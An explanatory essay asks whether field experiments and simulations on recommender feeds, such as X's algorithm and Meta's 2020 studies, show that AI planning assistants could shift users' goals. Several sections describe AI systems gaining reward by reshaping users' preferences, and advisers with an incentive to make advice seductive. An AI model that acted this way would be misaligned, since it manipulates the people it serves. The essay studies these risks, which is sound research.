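# Whether evidence from recommender systems applies to AI planning and decision assistants

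## Recommenders, planning assistants and the inference between them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user, such as social media posts, songs and films on streaming services, or products, usually by predicting how that user will respond. A planning assistant is an AI system that takes a goal from a user, proposes plans or options, argues for them, and may carry them out. Both leave the final decision to a person, who can ignore a recommended video or turn down a suggested job. Critics of recommenders nevertheless argue that years of freely choosing what to click have changed what people want. If they are right, planning assistants might also change what people want, and in more important decisions. Whether evidence from recommenders supports that prediction depends on how the two kinds of system work and on what it means for a person's wants to change.

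### How a recommender works

Suppose Hanna opens a video app one evening to learn how to adjust a bicycle brake. She types one query and watches a video that answers it. For the rest of the evening, she types no more queries and picks from the videos the app suggests.

Most commercial recommenders follow a similar design, which *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes in simplified form. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough filter then cuts the remaining items, which may number in the billions, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. A ranking model scores each candidate, and the top scorers become the recommendations. Many systems also compare the items with one another, so that Hanna does not get eight videos about brakes.

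A language model now helps YouTube find candidate videos. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers gave each video a short code derived from its content. They trained the model on viewers' watch histories and on video titles and transcripts, then trained it further to produce the code of a video that a given viewer had clicked. They used a hand-built reward for each click to decide which clicks to sample for this further training.

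The scoring step usually comes down to a sum. For each kind of response the system estimates a probability *p*, and the company attaches a weight *w* to that response:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The social network X has published much of its code, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces it backwards from the finished feed. X's main feed starts from about 1,700 candidate posts. A model predicts 15 kinds of response to each post, including likes, replies and reposts, and the weighted sum of these predictions is the post's base score. X did not publish the current weights, so outsiders can see which responses the system predicts but not which ones raise a post's score. A file that accompanied X's 2023 release gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. In a made-up example, one post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance of a reply, and a second has a 4% chance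 of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. If a like counts as 1, a reply counts as 27 and other responses are ignored, the posts score 0.127 and 0.31, so the second ranks higher even though fewer readers would like it.

Hanna scrolls past a news clip and watches a mountain-bike race to the end. The app logs both, and her log changes what she sees next. By eleven o'clock she has watched nine videos, six of them about mountain biking, a sport she had never followed. Her log, pooled with those of other viewers, can also feed the model's later training. Engineers call this a feedback loop because the system's output changes behaviour, and that behaviour shapes the next output.

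Clicks, watch time and return visits are engagement metrics, which are measured responses that designers build a system to increase. Stray and colleagues define engagement as behaviour that occurs in the ordinary use of a platform and that designers think correlates with value to the user, the platform or a third party. That correlation is loose, and *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) adds that such signals over-represent quick, emotional reactions at the expense of reflection. Companies know that engagement and value can differ, and several add other evidence to the score. YouTube, for example, surveys viewers about their satisfaction with earlier recommendations.

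### How a planning assistant works

That same month, a hospital three hours away offers Hanna a better-paid job. She lives near her sister and sees her sister's children most weekends. She asks an AI assistant whether she should take the job and move.

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each from a different user, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that career questions made up 26% of these, just behind health at 27%, and lists job offers and moves to a new city among the typical subjects.

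The engineer K. Eric Drexler described such a service step by step in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), before current assistants existed. His example of a planning task is engineering design. A conversational layer turns the client's loose wishes into a description of what the client wants. A second layer turns that description into explicit objectives and constraints, and revises them as the conversation continues. The core of the system then generates candidate plans, simulates them and scores them against those criteria, including constraints the client never voiced. Finally, the client gets the options with an explanation of each.

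In Hanna's case, the assistant asks about pay, rent, the length of the contract and what she would miss. It then writes three plans: accept and move, decline and ask her current employer for a raise, or accept for a trial period and keep her flat. It recommends the trial and explains why. A current assistant may do all of this in one run of generated text, with no separate score to inspect.

Some assistants also act for the user, whose role can shrink to approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes an agent that breaks a project into smaller steps and completes them on its own, for hours if necessary. According to OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026), when the company's personal agents, called dots, make a purchase, the user reviews the seller, the items and the total, then authorises the payment with a face or fingerprint scan.

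Recommenders and planning assistants can share technology, as YouTube's use of a language model shows, but they give the user different things. Hanna's video app picked from videos that other people had made, while her assistant wrote the options itself, along with the reasons for preferring one of them.

### Ends, steered choices and preference shifts

An end is something a person wants for its own sake, or treats as settled when choosing means. Being around while her sister's children grow up is an end for Hanna. The higher salary is a means, unless she has come to want it for its own sake.

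A steered choice is one the system influenced without changing the person's goals. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants that the system causes and that outlasts the choice itself. The two are easy to confuse because both can lead to the same action.

Suppose Hanna meant to refuse the job but accepts it after talking with the assistant. Perhaps the assistant found out that the hospital runs a four-day week, which leaves her long weekends with her family. Perhaps it suggested the trial period, which she had not thought of. Or it may have emphasized the salary and left out the weekends, and she would have refused if a friend had reminded her of them. In each case she wants what she wanted before, but the assistant steered her choice, whether its advice was good or bad.

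Suppose instead that over several weeks of conversation Hanna has come to see her attachment to her family as timidity, and her career as what she should arrange her life around. This is a preference shift if she would still rank them that way next year, when facing a different decision without the assistant, and if she would not have reached that ranking without it. She signs the same contract in every version, so the contract alone can't show whether her preferences shifted. They could also shift even if she refused the job as planned.

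Economists often treat choices as revealing preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call this a partial model because people have limited time and knowledge. They cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, without further assumptions about what counts as rational, no amount of observed behaviour reveals both what a person prefers and how well the person pursues it. Recommenders face the same difficulty on a huge scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, observe that many people seem to regret the time they spend on platforms that have studied their behaviour closely. They attribute this not only to company incentives but also to the assumption that what users do shows what they want.

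A simple model clarifies the difference between steering a user's choices and shifting their preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers, u_t, and the value of an item x to that user as the product u_t · x. The system presents a slate of items, s_t, and the user picks one. Steering occurs when a different slate changes the user's pick while u_t stays the same. A preference shift is a change in u at later times. Because preferences also drift on their own, a researcher needs to know how u would have changed without the system, and Carroll and colleagues propose to approximate this by simulating a recommender that shows items at random. Their method still infers u from choices, using an assumed rule that links the two, so an error in the rule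 can be mistaken for a change in the user's preferences.

Two things complicate Hanna's case. First, Franklin and colleagues stress that behaviour can produce preferences. If she moves, makes friends and a year later cares less about those weekends, a choice that was at first only steered has led to a preference shift. Second, wants differ in depth. A month after her evening of videos, she may follow mountain biking with real enthusiasm even without the app. That would be a preference shift, probably a harmless one, but weak evidence that software could loosen her attachment to her family.

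### Why the question matters

Drexler's 2019 report describes advanced AI as a collection of services that propose and carry out work, rather than a single agent with its own aims. People keep control by choosing among the proposals. Drexler concedes that the need for speed will exclude humans from some decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. In strategy, where quality matters more than speed, people can use AI's competence without giving up authority: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from January 2026, Drexler describes the same arrangement in more detail. Competing models generate plans, and people choose among them with help from other AI systems that look for problems and explain trade-offs. Results then inform revisions to both means and ends.

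Drexler notes that an adviser tuned to get results gains from making its advice persuasive, because advice that nobody follows achieves nothing. To remove this incentive to manipulate, he proposes tuning the adviser only for how well a plan would turn out if the client adopted it, ignoring how likely the client is to do so. He adds that competition may still favour systems with seductive advice, much as it favours news that attracts attention regardless of truth.

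People set the ends for a planning assistant when they state an objective and again when they pick a plan. Even with a perfectly neutral adviser, those ends stay human only if choosing among proposals leaves them so. If reading proposals, or living with the chosen ones, changes what people want, then the system has partly shaped the next objective they state. Recommenders are the largest existing trial of people choosing from options presented by a machine.

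### The inference in four steps

The argument from recommenders to planning assistants runs as follows.

1. Users of recommenders kept the final choice.
2. Their ends moved all the same.
3. Some feature of the recommender caused the movement.
4. Planning assistants have that feature.

If all four hold, we can expect planning assistants to change their users' goals too. That prediction needs all four, but the first two are enough to show that a right to choose does not by itself protect a person's goals, provided the system contributed to the change. This weaker claim needs only one sound example.

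The claim that users kept the final choice is false if they had no real choice. Hanna could refuse any video, but she never saw the thousands of candidates that the ranking model placed lower. The system determined her option set, meaning the options a person is shown out of all that exist. If this control left her no real choice, the evidence from recommenders comes from people without a choice, and we can infer little from it about an assistant that offers one.

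The claim people most often take for granted is that recommender systems changed users' ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his book *Human Compatible* that an algorithm built to maximise clicks will do so by making users' preferences more predictable. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) quotes the passage, calls Russell's claim bold and surprising, and asks what supports it. His argument explains what an algorithm would gain by changing people, but it doesn't measure whether they changed. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell himself, share his worry, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of unwanted influence on preferences in practice. The claim that recommenders changed users' ends fails if the system changed only what people clicked, or if their wants would have changed in the same way without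 it.

Even if a user's ends did change, the recommender may not be the cause. Stray and colleagues point out that the effects of social media also depend on how a platform displays content and what it lets users do. They add that researchers struggle to separate the recommender's influence from people's own habits of posting, sharing and watching across several platforms. Hanna might have taken up the new sport more because of a colleague who races. Even where an experiment ties a change to the recommender as a whole, the inference to planning assistants depends on which part caused it: the objective, the control over options, the repetition, or the learning across many users.

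The match with planning assistants fails if they lack the feature responsible for the effect in recommenders, or have it too weakly to matter. This step is also the most likely to change over time, because developers can alter how they train an assistant and what they count as success. Even if the match fails, assistants could still change people's goals by a route that recommenders never had, such as a long, well-argued conversation.

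### Three differences that might break it

People who doubt the inference usually point to one of three contrasts. All are plausible, and each is a claim to test.

Recommenders work through many small choices, while planning assistants help with a few large ones. Hanna picked nine videos in one evening, but she will decide whether to move to another city only a handful of times in her life. If repetition changes people, a single consultation should have little effect. But one move can change her daily life more than years of watching videos, and an assistant that also handles her shopping and calendar is involved in frequent decisions too. Useful evidence would show whether effects grow with exposure and how often people actually consult these systems.

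A recommender, such as a video feed, optimizes a metric that its operator chose, whereas an assistant starts from a goal that the user gives it. This contrast holds if the user's goal determines the advice. It weakens if the developer also trained the assistant to win approval or repeat visits, or if the goal was vague and the assistant filled in the rest.

The remaining difference is that a recommender learns from many users, while an assistant advises one. Stray and colleagues note that most recommenders find patterns across people, so the app could offer Hanna bike races because others who watched repair videos went on to watch races. With data from millions of viewers, a system can learn what holds the attention of someone like her without anyone understanding why. The model behind an assistant also talks with many people, even though it seems to have only Hanna's own account to go on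 when it advises her. In Drexler's own design, developers upgrade the assistant's components using pooled experience from use. How far an assistant differs from a recommender here depends on what developers keep from those conversations and which outcomes they reward when they train the next version.

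## What field experiments show about recommenders and users' ends

People with strong political views may seek out political posts, so heavy users of a social media feed could hold stronger views than light users even if the feed didn't change anyone's views. Field experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning the feed each person sees during ordinary use. Most of the large ones concern American politics, and political views are an imperfect stand-in for ends. Someone's opinion of a criminal investigation is very different from what Hanna feels about her sister's children. Someone's ranking of the country's problems is closer, because it concerns what matters most.

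### Seven weeks on X

The clearest change in opinion comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran it without the company's help and describe it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. At the time, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts.

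The polling firm YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Of these, 76% were on the algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

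This design contains two experiments, one testing the effect of turning the algorithm on among the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and the other testing the effect of turning it off among the remaining 3,759.

Switching the algorithm on moved several opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. An index of all the questions on policy and current events rose by 0.12 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th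 percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or nearly double it.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The overall index differed by 0.02 standard deviations, well within the range of chance. Switching it on or off did not affect which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party (affective polarization). The combined estimate for those two outcomes was almost exactly zero for both switches.

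At the end of the experiment, the averages in the four groups were as follows.

| Feed before and during the experiment | Shares Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment | Follows a conservative account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological, then chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% | 8.0% |
| Chronological, then algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% | 11.7% |
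| Algorithmic, then algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% | 9.8% |
| Algorithmic, then chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% | 10.0% |

On the three opinion questions, people who stayed on the chronological feed answered differently from the other groups, whose answers were similar. Those other groups had all used the algorithm before or during the experiment, so this is the pattern we would expect if the algorithm's effect lasts after a user turns it off. But people chose their starting feed, so comparing the top two rows with the bottom two gives weaker evidence than comparing the rows within each pair.

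Most of the shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents. Democrats' opinions hardly moved, though the sample was too small to test that difference reliably.

### How an effect can outlast the algorithm

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would have seen in each setting. The algorithmic feed contained about 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed, and 3% more liberal ones. Posts by political activists appeared 27% more often, and posts by news organisations 58% less often.

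Some users then followed the activists they had come across. Unlike clicking on a post, following an account brings its later posts into the chronological feed too. If Hanna had subscribed to four mountain-bike channels during her evening of videos, she would still have received their race videos after turning off recommendations the next morning.

To look for this consequence, Gauthier and colleagues compared what participants' chronological feeds contained, or would have contained, at the end of the seven weeks. Among people who began on the chronological feed, those who spent the experiment on the algorithmic feed would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. Turning the algorithm off at that point would have left much of the new material in place.

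This may explain the asymmetry. People who had used the algorithm before the experiment already followed accounts it had shown them. When the researchers moved them to the chronological feed, they kept following those accounts and reading their posts, so their opinions were unlikely to change back.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The experiment randomized which feed people used but not whom they followed, so it can't show that the new accounts changed anyone's mind. The posts in the algorithmic feed might have done so directly. The evidence on follows is also thin, since only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also older and better educated than the rest, and used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match, but they could not rule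 out unmeasured differences. For example, people who want more control over their feed may also react more strongly when they lose it.

Another pair of experiments changed which accounts people followed. In *Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity*, researchers gave X users an incentive to unfollow fiercely partisan accounts. The users' feelings toward the other party improved by 23.5% relative to a control group, and the improvement lasted at least six months. This makes the role of followed accounts more plausible. It doesn't show that the improvement would last if the old posts returned, because users who didn't follow the accounts again had a different feed for those six months.

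### The Meta experiments of 2020

For several years, the best-known evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little effect on political attitudes. It came from experiments with consenting users that academics conducted with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

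In one of these experiments, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of users from the default feed to a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), an account from the lead author's university, puts the sample at 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. The switch considerably changed what users saw. Political content and content from untrustworthy sources increased on both platforms, while uncivil content decreased on Facebook. Yet over the three-month study, users reported no significant change in affective polarization, political knowledge or polarization on issues.

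In one of two companion experiments on Facebook, researchers removed all reshared posts. Users saw far less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes stayed the same. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports the other experiment, which cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Both experiments were large enough to rule out average effects on affective polarization of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

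In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, recalls the provisional conclusion that algorithms had no measurable direct effect on politics. But the feed experiment compared people who had just stopped using an algorithm with people who were still using it. Suppose the algorithm moves each user's opinion by five points during the first month on a platform, and the opinion then stays there. Both groups would enter and leave the experiment five points from where they would otherwise be, and the researchers would measure a difference of zero. They could correctly conclude that turning the algorithm off does not restore the old opinions within three months, but they couldn't tell from this design whether the algorithm had moved those opinions in the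 first place.

The experiment on X gives this worry empirical support. The half that switched the algorithmic feed off resembles the Meta feed experiment and had the same null result. If Gauthier and colleagues had run only that half, they would also have found no effect on political opinions.

Still, the design could have missed an effect, but that isn't evidence that there was one. Facebook may have differed from X in its content, its users or its ranking. The followed accounts also explain the results of the two companion experiments less well. In those, the researchers reduced posts that included some from friends and pages users had chosen to follow, so old follows could not fully make up the loss. Either the users' opinions had formed earlier and persisted without more of these posts, or the posts had never had much effect on them.

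Experiments in which people leave a platform provide a partial check, because leaving also removes the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarization and a 2020 experiment in which it reduced reported support for Trump. Neither result is decisive. The 2018 result comes from an index that includes questions about which news people had seen, and the study's direct measures of affective polarization did not change significantly. The 2020 effect was not significant at the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

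### Hostility, and posts that users would rather not see

Neither the Meta experiments nor the change of feeds on X affected people's dislike of the other party, but a more targeted change did. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) kept participants on X's algorithmic feed but changed how prominent one type of post was. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

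Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, social distrust and support for undemocratic practices. About one post in ten expressed at least four of these attitudes and was counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own controls with unchanged feeds. The treatment lasted a week in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study.

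People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare each change to roughly three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than four degrees. Participants probably weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, because about three quarters noticed no effect on their experience of X.

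The week-long treatment's effects on feelings may have been brief. The final survey took place the day after the treatment ended, so the experiment can't show whether the warmth lasted. During the week, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, and those who saw more reported more of both. These differences were no longer significant in the final survey.

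In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) examined whether people wanted the posts that the algorithm on Twitter (now X) chose for them. In February 2023, they collected two sets of posts for each of 806 users, the top ten from the feed that Twitter ranked by predicted engagement and the top ten from a chronological feed. They mixed the posts and asked users about each one.

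Across all posts, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations. But for political posts, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those posts also made them feel worse about the other party. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the site. So, at least for politics, the company could raise engagement without giving people more of what they said they wanted.

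This is some evidence against the idea that recommenders simply train people to want whatever they serve. If long use had done that, users' stated wishes should have matched the algorithm's choices, and on political posts they didn't. The study can't exclude a smaller change, or one that happened years earlier. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm influences whom people follow over time, so the chronological feed in their comparison already reflected some of that influence. The Meta feed experiment has the same weakness.

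Asking people what they want would not necessarily produce a calmer politics either. When the researchers reranked the posts by users' stated wishes, the result contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because posts from the other political side disappeared. Hostility toward that side stayed at about the same level.

### The algorithm, the posts and the owner

The shift on X was to the right, but feed algorithms need not push people that way. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist whom Science Media Centre Spain consulted as an outside expert, thinks the shift may be a by-product of ranking for attention. On this view, the algorithm promoted political posts that attracted strong engagement, and more of those happened to be conservative in the United States in 2023. The data on X's feeds fit the first part of this explanation, since posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212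 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. The same ranking rule might favour the left in another country or period.

The owner may also have influenced the result. Elon Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump about a year after it. Gauthier and colleagues name the owner's preferences as one reason their result may not apply to other platforms. However, they also cite research showing that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016, under different owners, already prioritized right-wing content. Their experiment can't separate these influences because it replaced one whole feed with another, changing the ranking rule, the mix of posts and anything the company had adjusted by hand at the same time.

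Other experiments changed the content but not the ranking. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some creators mostly discussed politics, while others mostly avoided it. Gizmodo reported that the study had 4,716 participants and that the creators who mostly avoided politics had an outsized influence on their audience's politics.

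Together with the unfollowing experiments, this suggests that much of what people attribute to algorithms is ordinary persuasion by other people. The recommender selects which persuaders a user sees. That selection can still have a large effect, since someone can't follow an activist they have never heard of. But the same ranking rule could have a different effect, or almost none, with other material to rank.

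Experiments on individual users also miss how an algorithm can affect everybody by changing what people post. Milli and colleagues point out that people learn what the algorithm rewards and post more of it. Those posts also appear in chronological feeds, so both groups in an experiment see them, and comparing the groups cannot measure their effect. The algorithm's total influence could therefore be larger than any of these studies measured.

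### How much of the sceptics' case survives

Sceptics were asking for evidence before most of these experiments existed. In 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff responded to Russell's claim about click-through in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*. Freitas-Groff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would modify its users, but doubted that existing ones did. Freitas-Groff argued that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any gain from doing so would probably be lost in the noise and be small compared with the gain from showing people things they already like.

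Freitas-Groff also distinguished changing people's preferences from changing what they know about. An algorithm may introduce someone to a YouTube channel because the person will then predictably watch its later videos. The person now knows about the channel, but their preferences have changed only if they would want something different given the same information.

A broader objection concerns the standard of proof. Companies earn money from attention, their algorithms are powerful, and politics has become more hostile. These facts justify investigating whether the algorithms contributed to the hostility, but they don't justify confidence that they did. Americans' dislike of the opposing party was growing decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew fastest among the groups least likely to use the internet. People have also spread dangerous rumours on messaging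 apps that have no recommender. And when a platform changes its product after a public outcry, it may be responding only to the outcry, not to evidence of harm.

Later experiments partly address this. Researchers randomly assigned people to a feed algorithm and measured the change in their political opinions, so the belief that an algorithm can change those opinions no longer rests on reasoning alone. They also found that the algorithm affected whom people chose to follow, not just what they clicked while it was running.

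None of these experiments tested whether an algorithm had learned to make its users more predictable, and the shift on X could have happened without that. The experiments also don't explain the long rise in partisan hostility. Freitas-Groff's distinction remains a serious obstacle too, because a feed can change a user's priorities by changing their beliefs about the world while their ends stay the same. A user who reads about crime every day may come to rank it as a more urgent problem because they now believe it is rising, even though they care about safety exactly as much as before. To tell whether a feed had changed users' ends or only their beliefs, researchers would have to give both groups the same facts and ask again, which the X experiment did not do.

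That test may be too strict, though, because people rarely change their deepest commitments without also learning something or meeting someone new. Someone who joins a religion after years of talking with believers has learned a lot, but few would deny that what they want has also changed. A more useful test for recommenders is whether the new priority remains when the flow of posts stops. The experiments on X don't settle that either, because people who left the algorithmic feed kept following the same accounts.

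### What moved and what did not

Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, proposed making such claims testable by measuring what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think, and then testing how each affects the next. Studies at the time had between them found evidence for every link, but the effects were often small and the measures too inconsistent to connect the links into a loop. Gauthier and colleagues have since measured feeds, opinions and follows in a single experiment. No one has yet tested whether the new opinions led people to follow the new accounts, which would complete the loop.

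The results differ sharply according to what the researchers measured.

| Outcome | Where it moved | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Time and activity | Fell when Meta's algorithm went off; engagement rose when X's came on | Reranking hostile posts on X |
| Accounts followed | More conservative accounts when X's algorithm came on | When X's algorithm went off |
| Opinions on issues | Moved right when X's algorithm came on | When X's algorithm went off; Meta experiments |
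| Feelings toward the other party | Reranking hostile posts; unfollowing partisan accounts | Either switch on X; Meta experiments |
| Party identification | Nowhere | Either switch on X |
| Personal values and life goals | Not measured | Not measured |

Time spent is the easiest outcome for a recommender to change. According to NYU CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time each day on the platform than the average American user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. But this is weak evidence about users' ends, because people can spend less time on something and still want it just as much.

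Party identification is the closest thing in these studies to a settled commitment, and it did not change. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. Influence might also build up over years, but seven weeks of data can't confirm either possibility.

Policy priorities fall somewhere between a reaction to one post and a person's ends, since they can affect how someone votes or argues away from the platform. On one platform, during one summer, the feed people used changed how they ranked their country's problems, even though they could scroll past any post and follow whomever they liked. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing a change in ends, but none of them asked people what they wanted from their own lives.

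## How an engagement objective can reward changing the user

Switching on X's algorithm shifted opinions, but the experiment couldn't show which part of the feed was responsible. The engagement objective is a plausible cause, because a recommender can increase engagement either by finding better posts for its users or by changing them so that they click more.

### From the next click to the next hundred

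The ranking score introduced earlier is a weighted sum of predictions about immediate responses only. In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, report that X published new weights in August 2026 and cut the weight of a reply from 13.5 to 5. The description X (2026) released with its code in May of that year lists 15 responses to predict, including blocks and reports, which count against a post. All 15 are responses to the post on the screen, so the score includes no prediction of what the viewer will want later.

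A system that chooses each item only for its immediate reward is called myopic. The alternative is long-horizon optimization, in which the system chooses what to show now for its effect on the total reward over many later steps. Over T steps, that total is

E[r(u₁, s₁) + r(u₂, s₂) + … + r(u_T, s_T)]

Here E is the expected value, r is the reward, such as a click, and u_t and s_t are the user's preferences and the slate at step t, as before. The preferences at each step depend partly on the previous slate, so today's slate affects the total through both today's clicks and the preferences that influence tomorrow's clicks. Designers often multiply a reward that is n steps away by γⁿ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

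In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that maximizing clicks favours changing users' preferences so that they become more predictable. The algorithm can then supply items they are likely to click, and so gets more clicks than it would by showing them what they already like. He adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click, and he counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the algorithm only has to learn which actions increase its reward, and some of those actions change the user.

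Predictability matters less here than Russell's wording suggests, because a person who ignores every post is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks. Total clicks increase when a user is very likely to click on something the system can supply.

Suppose Hanna's video app can show her either repair videos or mountain-bike races. She clicks on a repair video with probability 0.5, however many she has seen. She clicks on a race with probability 0.3 for the first ten showings, and with probability 0.8 afterwards because she has come to enjoy the sport. Over 100 showings, the repair videos yield 100 × 0.5 = 50 expected clicks, and the races yield (10 × 0.3) + (90 × 0.8) = 75.

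A myopic system compares 0.3 expected clicks for a race with 0.5 for a repair video and keeps showing repair videos. A system that maximizes total expected clicks shows races, but only if Hanna stays long enough. The first ten races yield two fewer expected clicks than ten repair videos would, and each later race yields 0.3 more than a repair video. After 16 showings the races are still behind, with 7.8 expected clicks against 8.0, and after 17 they lead by 8.6 to 8.5. If Hanna deletes the app after 15 videos, changing her taste will have lowered the expected total.

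The incentive therefore exists only if the system shows enough videos for later clicks to make up for the early loss, and gives those later clicks enough weight. With unlimited showings, races yield more discounted clicks than repair videos only if γ is above about 0.91, so a system that discounts by 10% per showing (γ = 0.9) would stay with repair videos. A smaller change in the user also weakens the incentive. If Hanna's probability of clicking on a race rose only to 0.52, the system would need 110 showings to break even. It would also need data, perhaps from other users, that showed the rise after the tenth race.

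The same arithmetic applies if Hanna hasn't acquired a new taste and has only learned who the riders are, because an objective that counts clicks doesn't reward the system for distinguishing the two.

### What happens to simulated users

Researchers have studied this incentive mainly through theory and simulation, where they can observe preferences directly. The simulation by Carroll and colleagues represents a user's preferences as a direction on a circle. Users choose at random from each slate, but are more likely to choose items that match their preferences. Their preferences then change according to a model from economics, in which people drift towards tastes that suit the content they expect to see, while giving some weight to their current tastes. For example, someone who expects a feed full of races drifts towards liking races.

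The simulated users all began with preferences near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices less random when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards one of those points. They trained one recommender to be myopic and another with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring more reward over time.

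The long-horizon system moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic system moved them in the same direction, but less. With random recommendations, users' preferences stayed more varied and drifted towards the opposite region.

To judge whether a preference shift is worrying, Carroll and colleagues ask how much the user would have valued the items they chose if their preferences had been different. They consider both the preferences the user started with and those the user would have developed under random recommendations. They call these "safe shifts" because they trust them not to be especially harmful. If a user loves a feed that would have bored them under both of these sets of preferences, the distance from safety is large. To penalize such shifts, they trained further systems to maximize the sum of the user's valuations under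 current preferences and both alternatives, instead of current engagement alone.

| System | Engagement | Same items valued by starting preferences | Same items valued by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

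Planning over a long horizon increased engagement by 31%, but it produced feeds that users would not have valued with their original preferences. The penalty largely corrected this, but it also reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by about 30%, to below that of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might not accept it.

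A real company also can't observe its users' preferences, so the researchers trained a model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, and used it as a practice environment for new recommenders. The model correctly ranked the penalized system above the unpenalized one. But it gave the unpenalized system a combined score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36, so a company relying on such a model could badly underestimate a harmful shift.

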